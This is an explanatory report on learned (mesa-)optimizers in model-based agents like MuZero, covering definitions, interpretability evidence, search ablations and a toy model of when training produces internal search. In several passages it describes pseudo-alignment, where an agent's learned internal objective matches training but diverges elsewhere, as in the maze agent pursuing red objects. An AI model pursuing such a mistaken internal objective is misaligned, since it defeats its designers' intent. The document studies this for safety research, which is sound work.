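# Learned Optimizers in the Planning, Value and Inference Components of Model-Based Agents

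## What is a learned optimizer, and which parts of a model-based agent could contain one?

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained neural network, or part of one, that searches among options for those that score well on some internal criterion. A model-based agent is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Most such agents combine several trained networks with a search algorithm that programmers wrote, so they contain one optimizer by design. Training may also create optimizers inside the networks. Determining whether it has, and in which networks, requires both a definition of "optimizer" and experiments.

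### Optimizers that training produces

A neural network computes its output from its input and from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them against a training objective: a loss to reduce or, in reinforcement learning, a reward to increase. Gradient descent, the usual method, works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss $L$ and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

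$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights and $\eta$ the step size. Repeating this update many times amounts to a search through possible networks. Programmers choose the objective and the update rule, but not the computation that the final weights carry out.

That computation could itself be a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition and is called the base optimizer. If the network it produces also fits, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the paper's opposite of "meta"). The base optimizer selects networks according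 to the training objective, or base objective, while the mesa-optimizer selects its outputs according to its internal objective, or mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the internal objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training.

The phrase "learned optimizer" has another meaning in machine learning. In work such as *Celo2* (2026), it refers to a weight-update rule that researchers train on a range of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization, place it one level above the base optimizer, and leave it aside.

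Their definition concerns what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Similarly, training tunes image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers generally produce labels without running an optimization. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP that optimizers are defined by their structure because behaviour on the training data can't distinguish a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal from a set of heuristics with the same outputs. The two can behave very differently once the situation changes.

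The standard illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would give identical scores on all of these mazes, so we cannot tell from the training results which objective the agent has learned. The difference appears in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. There, an agent whose internal objective is to reach doors goes to the blue door, while one whose internal objective is to reach red things navigates skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second outcome pseudo-alignment, meaning that the internal objective agrees with the training objective on past data but differs from it elsewhere.

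An agent that walks to red objects may be searching over routes with redness as its criterion, or it may have a reflex that turns it toward red pixels. Its destination shows that it learned the wrong tendency, which is worrying in itself, but doesn't show whether it contains an optimizer. Finding out requires looking inside the network. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected this to be hard because networks were difficult to interpret and "optimizer" had no general and precise definition.

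### The parts of a model-based agent

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as the combination of a model, known or learned, with the learning of a value or policy function that covers the whole range of states. The agent acts in steps. In state $s_t$ it takes action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The goal is a high total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected total:

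$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

An agent can store an estimate of this number in a network's weights, compute one by trying out future actions in a model, or combine the two. A generic agent divides this work among its parts.

| Part | What it does | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| State encoder | Turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into an internal vector | Training |
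| World model | Predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action | Training, or programmers where the rules are known |
| Policy prior | Gives each action a probability, which tells the search what to try first | Training |
| Value function | Estimates the total future reward from a state | Training |
| Search procedure | Tries out actions in the world model and settles on one | Programmers, with a few exceptions |
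| Inference network | Estimates hidden facts about the situation from what the agent observes | Training |

In a board game, the agent chooses a move roughly as follows. The encoder processes the position, and the policy prior picks out a few promising moves. The world model predicts what each would lead to, and the value function scores the results. The search procedure uses those scores to decide which sequence of moves to extend next. When the search has used its allotted computation, the agent plays the best move it found. The search is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time and concentrates on the promising branches. MuZero, which runs this search over a learned world model, is the best-known example of such an agent.

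Not every agent has all of these parts. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, used the rules of the game as its world model, so it did not need to learn one. Inference networks appear mostly in agents that see only part of their situation, or whose world model has to represent chance. These networks perform amortized inference, meaning that they output the answer to an inference problem directly instead of solving each case from scratch, as a conventional method would.

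The hand-written search is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, since it looks through possible moves for those with high estimated value. It is not a learned optimizer, because programmers wrote it instead of training it by gradient descent. Much of its criterion is learned, though, because the scores that guide it come from the value function. It is an open question whether the learned parts around the search contain learned optimizers. A policy prior might arrive at its probabilities by looking ahead internally, or a value function might reach its estimate by comparing continuations, each with a criterion that no programmer specified.

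Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how a value function could contain a learned optimizer. TreeQN is an agent whose estimate of $Q$ includes a built-in tree search over internal representations of states. A plain deep Q-network, which learns action values with no search in its design, could in principle learn a similar algorithm if it were expressive enough, and would then be a learned optimizer.

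Most discussion of hidden optimizers in model-based agents has centred on the world model, because environments often contain people with goals, and predicting their behaviour well may require something close to simulating their deliberation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such prediction might require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives", and that a network able to reason about optimizers could reuse the same machinery to optimize. The argument applies to any network that has to predict people, but it is strongest for networks that only predict. The parts that propose, evaluate and infer have had less attention, even though proposing and evaluating affect the agent's choice more directly.

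### A scale of evidence

Researchers use words like "planning" and "search" for findings of very different strength, so it helps to rank the possible findings from weakest to strongest. A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

1. An observer can decode the agent's future actions from the network's activations.
2. Those representations of future actions causally affect what the agent does now.
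3. The network represents several alternatives and compares them.
4. The comparison follows an internal criterion.
5. That criterion differs from the training objective.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a study of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, defines the lower half of the scale precisely. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model $m$ must predict each later action from the current activations $z_t$ and the later state $s_k$, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$. Second, altering $z_t$ must change the agent's actions in the way $m$ then predicts. Search also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best.

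Planning, as most of this literature uses the word, falls between those two. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. An agent that drafts one route, detects that a wall blocks it and drafts another would qualify, even if it never represented two routes at once. Look-ahead is weaker still. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a chess network represents a future move along one line of play and depends on it to choose its present move. They reserve the word "search" for comparing different lines, and did not test whether the network does this.

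A network becomes a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense only at step 4, where it compares alternatives by its own criterion. The definition doesn't require that criterion to differ from the training objective, since a network could search internally for exactly what its training rewarded. The scale includes a mismatch between the two because such a mismatch led the maze agent toward the wrong objects.

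People can also agree on the facts at step 4 and still disagree about the verdict. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a Sokoban network and found that it represents competing routes and has a mechanism by which the stronger route suppresses the weaker. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, yet the activations that determine which route wins don't measure route length. Short routes tend to win because the network finishes building them sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these activations as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward, and they conclude that mesa-optimizers which act as agents exist. A reader who interprets "explicitly represented" strictly could accept every measurement but object that part of the network's criterion for choosing routes, the preference for short ones,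 comes from timing and isn't represented by any score.

### Probes, patching and extra computation

Most of the evidence comes from three methods. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. In a game-playing agent, the fact might be the direction in which the agent will later push a box. For each possible answer $k$, the probe learns a vector $w_k$ and computes the score $w_k^\top g$ from the activations $g$. It then predicts the answer with the highest score. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's wide use on language models and its limitations.

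A successful probe may be working out the answer itself rather than reading it from the agent's activations, since in a deterministic game the current position may already reveal a good deal about later moves. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw observation and found them far worse than probes on the agent's activations. Jenner and colleagues ran their probe on a copy of the chess network with random weights, where it predicted where a piece would land two moves ahead with 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the trained network.

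Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is easy to extract from the network, which may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care over what to conclude from the presence of information. A probe can also rely on the wrong features. The 2025 dissection of the Sokoban network found that earlier probes had put weight on features that merely correlated with the plan, which made the probes less effective for changing the agent's behaviour.

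Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves toward "Paris". If it does, the output depends on information about the landmark in those activations. A related technique skips the second input and adds a probe's vector $w_k$ to the activations to see whether the agent acts as if fact $k$ were true.

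The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the normal behaviour. Putting activations from a normal run into a run on the altered input tests whether they are sufficient to restore that behaviour. If either of two components can do a job alone, disrupting one at a time changes nothing, so the test for necessity misses both. The test for sufficiency misses them when the job needs both, because restoring only one changes nothing. Some networks also have backup components that partly take over when an experimenter disables the main one.

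A patching result also depends on the pair of inputs used. The Louvre sentence locates where the model handles landmarks, while an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where it handles language. Neither result supports a claim about other kinds of input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the conclusion. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave abnormally, which would make claims based on them unreliable.

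Probes and patching can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects on a grid and applied both methods to every layer. In the middle layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count poorly. Yet when they moved one such patch from a run with two objects into a run with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on the same patches recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but moving the patches had no effect. The experiment used one small network and a toy task, so it is little evidence of how often the mismatch occurs. It does show that a decodable plan may have no effect on the network's output, and that a failed probe does not rule out a plan.

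The extra-computation test measures only behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a planner should do better with more time to compute. They trained a recurrent network, which carries its state forward from step to step, to play Sokoban without a world model. When they gave it extra steps at the start of a puzzle, before it committed to a strategy, it solved considerably more puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 and found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with the benefit declining slightly beyond sixteen.

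A gain of this kind shows that the network does something useful with repeated computation, which a fixed table of responses could not do. It does not identify the computation, since gradually refining a single plan would produce the same gain as searching over many. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they chose to measure behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who wants a capable agent, but it does not show whether the network contains a learned optimizer, which depends on the network's structure. The test also requires a network that can run for longer, so it does not apply to one that produces its answer in a single fixed pass. It is more informative when combined with a probe. Bush and colleagues decoded their agent's plan at each of 15 extra rounds of computation and found that it grew more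 accurate over those rounds.

To get evidence that a network compares options, researchers need more specific interventions, in which they find the rival options inside the network and disrupt the competition between them. In the later Sokoban work, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally, the route with slightly stronger activations suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. To identify the criterion, researchers also need a situation in which the candidate criteria would lead to different actions, as with the blue doors in the maze.

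## How does MuZero divide the work between its built-in search and its learned networks?

DeepMind's MuZero combines a hand-written tree search with three trained networks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari video games and matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero had the advantage of a perfect simulator of the rules. The search and the networks are separate pieces of software, so researchers can remove or replace one and measure how much worse the agent plays.

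### One decision, step by step

A representation network $h$ first encodes the recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, as a vector $s^0$ called the latent state. A dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy prior $p$ and a value estimate $v$:

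$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The search grows a tree with $s^0$ at its root, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation walks down the tree from the root. At every node it takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled between 0 and 1. $P$ is the action's prior probability, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

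The second term favours actions that have a high prior and few visits. Suppose the search has passed through a node 100 times. Move A has a prior of 0.8, 90 visits and an average result of 0.55, while move B has a prior of 0.2, 10 visits and an average of 0.50. With $c$ at 1.25, A scores about 0.66 and B about 0.73, so the next simulation tries B despite its lower average. If B's prior were 0.01 and A's 0.99, B would score about 0.51 and A about 0.69, so the next simulation would try A.

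When the walk reaches an untried action, $g$ predicts the reward and the new latent state, and $f$ supplies a prior and a value for it. The value estimate $v^l$ at this new node, $l$ steps down, takes the place of playing the game out to its end. Each simulation calls $g$ and $f$ only once, because the tree stores all earlier predictions. The search then passes the result back up the path. For the node at depth $k$ it computes

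$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r^{l} + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

and folds this number into the running average $Q$.

MuZero chooses its move by visit count $N$ rather than by the highest average value $Q$. A move visited three times may have a high average because of one optimistic estimate, whereas the average for a move visited 500 times is based on many estimates. During training, MuZero samples a move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ favours the most visited move more strongly.

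Programmers wrote the selection formula, the averaging of values and the rule for choosing the final move, none of which contains knowledge of any game. The networks supply every reward, value, prior and next state in the formula. The environment supplies the list of legal moves only at the root, so the search can reach impossible positions deeper in the tree. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found such positions in a search tree for Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. In some nodes a stone was placed on an occupied point, and in others play continued after one side had won. The value estimates still stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

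### What the networks learn from

MuZero generates its own training data by playing with the search switched on. For each sampled position, training runs the dynamics network forward for $K = 5$ steps along the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \right]$$

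A small penalty on large weights completes the loss. The reward target $u$ is the reward the environment gave. The policy target $\pi$ comes from the visit counts at the root, so if 600 of 800 simulations began with one move, the target for that move is 0.75 at a temperature of 1. The value target in Atari is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

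which adds up $n = 10$ steps of real reward and then uses $\nu$, the search's own estimate of the value at the root, for everything later. In board games the value target is simply the final result.

The search starts from the network's prior and shifts its visits toward moves that turn out well, so its visit counts usually give a better policy than the prior. The network learns to match this policy target, and the next search starts from the updated prior. This loop is known as expert iteration, the term used in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026). The search has no weights, and gradient descent does not run through it. The networks learn from it only by training to match its visit counts and value estimates.

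### Value equivalence and the latent state

MuZero's loss does not compare the predicted latent state with the true next state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". It is trained only to support predictions of reward, value and policy.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give this idea a precise form. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator computes the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of wherever the step leads:

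$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if the Bellman update for each policy, applied to each function, gives the same result in the model as in the environment. Proper value equivalence requires only that every policy in the set has the same value function in both. Many different models can meet this condition. If a state consists of a part $x$ that affects future reward and a part $y$ that does not, such as the background of an image, the model can let $y$ evolve in any way. Planning in any model that meets the condition for every deterministic policy yields an optimal policy for the real environment. Grimm and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on how far a model departs from proper value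 equivalence.

This matters for hidden optimizers because it leaves the latent state free to hold more than the board position. In Go, the latent state has 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, far more than it takes to record which points hold stones. The spare capacity could hold partial results of some analysis of the position, which each further call to $g$ might extend. Schrittwieser and colleagues made a similar suggestion after MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero at Go with a smaller network (16 processing blocks per position against 20). They proposed that MuZero might be "caching its computation in the search tree" and deepening its understanding with each step. Comparing playing strength cannot test this idea, since a different network trained in a different way might be stronger for other reasons.

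Guei and colleagues examined the latent states by training a decoder to turn them back into boards and screens. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted steps but blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, errors in small moving objects appeared sooner. Because the training loss included the decoder's error, it trained the model to encode the board in its latent states, and the board may be harder to decode from ordinary MuZero's. A decoder trained to recover boards would also miss anything else the latent states contain.

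The loss does not guarantee value equivalence either. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of MuZero's kind can favour an incorrect model when the model makes random predictions. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. A model that samples these two states with equal probability is correct, but its value differs from the real one by 1 half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so training favours the incorrect model. MuZero's original dynamics network avoids this problem because it makes a single fixed prediction, but variants with random models do not.

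### What remains when the search is switched off

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves at evaluation. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, with ten runs each. The tasks were 9×9 Go, Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, and control of three simulated bodies. Variants that did not use the full search to compute targets looked only one step ahead. Scores are scaled so that 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero.

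| Variant | Full search sets targets | Search picks training moves | Search picks evaluation moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search contributed most of its benefit during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted on its policy prior alone kept about 90% of full performance. It kept at least 87% in six of the eight tasks and lost nothing in Hero. But it kept only 32.6% on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum, and 55.5% on 9×9 Go. In Go, the agent won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program when it acted without search, compared with 72% when it used search.

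When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the resulting policies were still reasonably strong, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. A shallow search can be enough because the values at its leaves already reflect earlier rounds of improvement, so each round adds a step or two of lookahead to what the networks have learned.

Larger searches at evaluation gave mixed results. Across the tasks tested, which did not include Go, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the baseline. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also found that results differed between domains. In Atari, gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well with one simulation, which amounts to following the prior. They concluded that the raw policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In full-size Go,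 MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training.

The choice of tasks may partly explain why search has only a small effect at evaluation. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments do not require much sophisticated reasoning. If so, a good learned policy would be enough, and search would add little.

### Why the search depends on the policy prior

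A search can improve on the prior only if the world model is right about moves the prior would not make. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how often that holds. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the reward the environment would give.

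The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps, but the error grew with the horizon even when the agent followed its usual behaviour. He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Early versions of the model also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so an agent planning with such a model can miss a much better policy.

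They next gave the search a uniform prior, treating all actions alike, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This "free search" worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored only the learned prior, the search beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never in Breakout. The unmodified Breakout agents, which used the value network at the leaves, did clearly better with search than without, so much of the benefit of search in that game probably comes from the value network.

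The prior matters partly because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads forward and every other action rules out any reward. A search that samples 1,000 random action sequences in a perfect model has a 63% chance of finding the correct sequence if it is three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance if it is ten steps long.

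When the model is learned, the prior also keeps the search where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that simulations guided by the learned prior had smaller prediction errors than those guided by a uniform one. The prior is trained to imitate the agent's behaviour, and the model is most accurate on that behaviour. The same guidance makes it hard for the search to find actions to which the prior assigns very low probability, which matters for whether one component could steer the whole agent.

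Like the model, the value function is evidently unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn without using the prior and then takes the highest value it finds. Performance collapsed even when the search used the true simulator and the value function was the only learned component left.

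These failures seem hard to square with MuZero's strength at board games. Guei and colleagues offer an explanation that applies when the prior and value network are in place. If the estimate from one simulation is the true value plus an error, then the average over $n$ simulations is

$$\overline{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t$$

and errors that fall on both sides of the truth partly cancel. They measured such cancellation in Go, where averaging over many predicted steps reduced the error considerably. In Pong it made no difference, but the errors stayed within bounds. The remedy has limits: in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

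### The same division in later agents

Current agents largely keep MuZero's division of work between search and learned networks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents search-derived policy and value targets as the core of the method. *WorldPlanner* (2025) applies a similar division to robots. A hand-written tree search runs on a learned model that predicts camera images, and a learned policy proposes the short action sequences that form the tree's branches. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero designed to learn from less data. It takes part of its value target from the search and part from rewards in real play, because an inaccurate model can make the search's estimates unreliable early in training.

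The newest evidence suggests that the value function causes more of the problem. Chang and colleagues started from MR.Q, an agent for simulated robots that learns a world model but acts directly from its policy network. Adding a three-step search cut its average score from 1.46 to 0.67 on one group of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another. Its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar agent, yet the same search helped TD-MPC2 in 12 of 17 tasks and MR.Q in only one. The difference came from overestimation, because the search picks actions that the value function overrates, and the value function had trained on the policy network's choices, not the search's.

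Chang and colleagues then had the agent use the lowest of ten value estimates. With this change and some minor adjustments, the agent with search outscored the original MR.Q on three of four groups of tasks. On the hardest group, which uses humanoid robots with hands, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.58. Search at decision time can therefore help more than the 2020 results suggest, although the larger set of value functions may account for some of the gain.

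### Where the competence sits

In most domains tested, a trained MuZero's skill is mainly in its network weights. Search was essential for learning that skill, and in Go and Acrobot it remains essential after training. With a uniform prior and no value network, the same search was useless in two of three games.

The policy network may not have learned to search, even though it trained on a search's output and plays nearly as well. The training loss rewards only a match with the search's visit counts, so a network that matches them using heuristics scores as well as one that looks ahead. For example, when a Gomoku opponent threatens to complete five in a row, the search in early games finds the block by trying continuations. After thousands of such games, a network could produce the same move by recognizing the shape of four stones with an open end, without representing any future move.

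He et al. speculate that the learned model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer representation from which to compute values and policies. If so, the dynamics network would be useful as additional processing, whether or not it resembles planning.

None of these experiments reaches even the lowest level on the scale of evidence, because none tried to decode the agent's future actions from the policy network. Guei and colleagues decoded boards, and the others changed the software around the networks and recorded scores and prediction errors.

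The errors on unusual actions are slight evidence against a general planner inside the networks. A value function that computed the consequences of actions should handle an unusual action better than one that had memorized typical positions. But an internal planner would have learned its model of the game from the same data, with the same gaps, and could fail on the same actions.

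## Does a built-in search remove the pressure to learn another one?

MuZero already contains a planner, so training may not push its networks to learn planning as well. Hubinger and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2019, in a wider account of when to expect training to produce learned optimizers. They relied on theory rather than experiments because they expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

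### Conditions for and against a learned optimizer

Some tasks don't require search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce anything more complex. In Go or chess, most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. Training can only prepare heuristics that work across many positions, whereas a network that searches can work out a move for the position it faces. This advantage is greater in more varied tasks.

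Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than an algorithm that finds a path through any maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training process that favours short descriptions strongly enough might produce a general maze solver, even if the training used only one maze.

The network's design also affects whether it learns a search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, but any limit on size adds to the pressure for compression, because the network has to fit as much skill as it can into its weights. Memory also helps, since a recurrent network can save intermediate results and continue a long computation at the next step. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimizer, however good its answers are.

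A penalty on running time discourages learned optimizers, because it favors heuristics worked out during training, which leave the network less to compute when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimizer.

The other obstacle is what they call reachability. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it finds a search algorithm only if performance improves steadily, or almost steadily, along the way. But a search algorithm may not improve performance until much of it is in place. For example, a network gains nothing from listing candidate moves if it can't predict where they lead.

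A critic commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, argued that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. AlphaZero's built-in search gets the first two from the exact rules of the game. A policy network that searched internally would have to learn its own substitute for the rules. In MuZero, that substitute would duplicate the dynamics network, which the policy network cannot call while computing its output.

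### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues express the argument from variety as a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Counting the bits that gradient descent supplies is less straightforward. One suggestion in the forum comments was to use the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If that fraction is one in 1,024, training has supplied ten bits. This measure is informal because the space of weight settings is infinite.

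Suppose a task consists of $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can perform $x$ bits of search, and divides the rest equally among the $N$ situations. The $x$ bits don't have to be divided, because the network can search afresh in every situation. Training then settles on

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

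The paper gives no numbers. As an illustration, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - 2x/N = 0$, or $x = N/2$. $x$ can be at most 100, where building the search uses up the whole budget.

| Situations ($N$) | Internal search ($x^*$) | Bits per situation from training | Total | Total with no internal search |
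|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Internal search barely improves the total with ten situations but improves it tenfold with a thousand. In the larger case, training is best used to build the strongest possible search and no heuristics.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two situations share a policy. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well at many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If a thousand situations are variations on ten patterns, $N$ should be closer to ten. The critic of search also doubted that $f(x)$ could be the same for every environment, because an efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the connections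 never form a loop. Hubinger replied that $f(x)$ does vary, but that tasks probably differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to learn to optimize.

### Adding a search that programmers wrote

The paper's remarks on hard-coded optimization are directly relevant to MuZero. With hard-coded optimization, the network supplies only the objective, and programmers supply the algorithm that optimizes it. Hubinger and colleagues reason that the stronger this algorithm is, the less optimization the network has to do implicitly, so built-in Monte Carlo tree search "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

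The paper later returns to the idea for a different reason. A designer who writes the search can also train its objective directly, for instance by training a network to predict reward. This training pushes the network to predict accurately, even where a wrong prediction would happen to lead to good behaviour. But the training data don't settle what the network will predict in unfamiliar situations, so a built-in search can pursue the wrong thing even without a second optimizer.

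The toy model can be extended to include a built-in search. The extension below is not part of the paper, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let the built-in search contribute $h$ bits in every situation. If these bits simply add to the others, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + h$$

Since $h$ is the same for every $x$, the best $x$ does not change. At $N = 100$, training would still produce a 50-bit internal search even if the built-in search contributed 500 bits.

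The result is different if both searches find the same bits, so that only the larger one counts:

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + \max(x, h)$$

At $N = 100$, a 50-bit internal search gives a total of $75 + 50 = 125$, as long as $h$ is no more than 50. An agent with no internal search gets $100 + h$, so internal search gives a higher total only when $h$ is below 25. This threshold is 2.5 at $N = 10$ and 90 at $N = 1{,}000$. A built-in search of $h = 30$ bits would therefore remove the incentive to learn another search at $N = 10$ and $N = 100$, but not at $N = 1{,}000$.

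Even below the threshold, gradient descent might not develop an internal search. If $N = 100$ and $h = 20$, the total with no internal search is 120. A weak internal search takes resources to build and adds nothing that the built-in search hasn't already found, so the total falls to 116 at $x = 20$. It does not pass 120 again until $x$ reaches about 28. A training process that only makes small improvements would stay at $x = 0$ and never reach the better total of 125.

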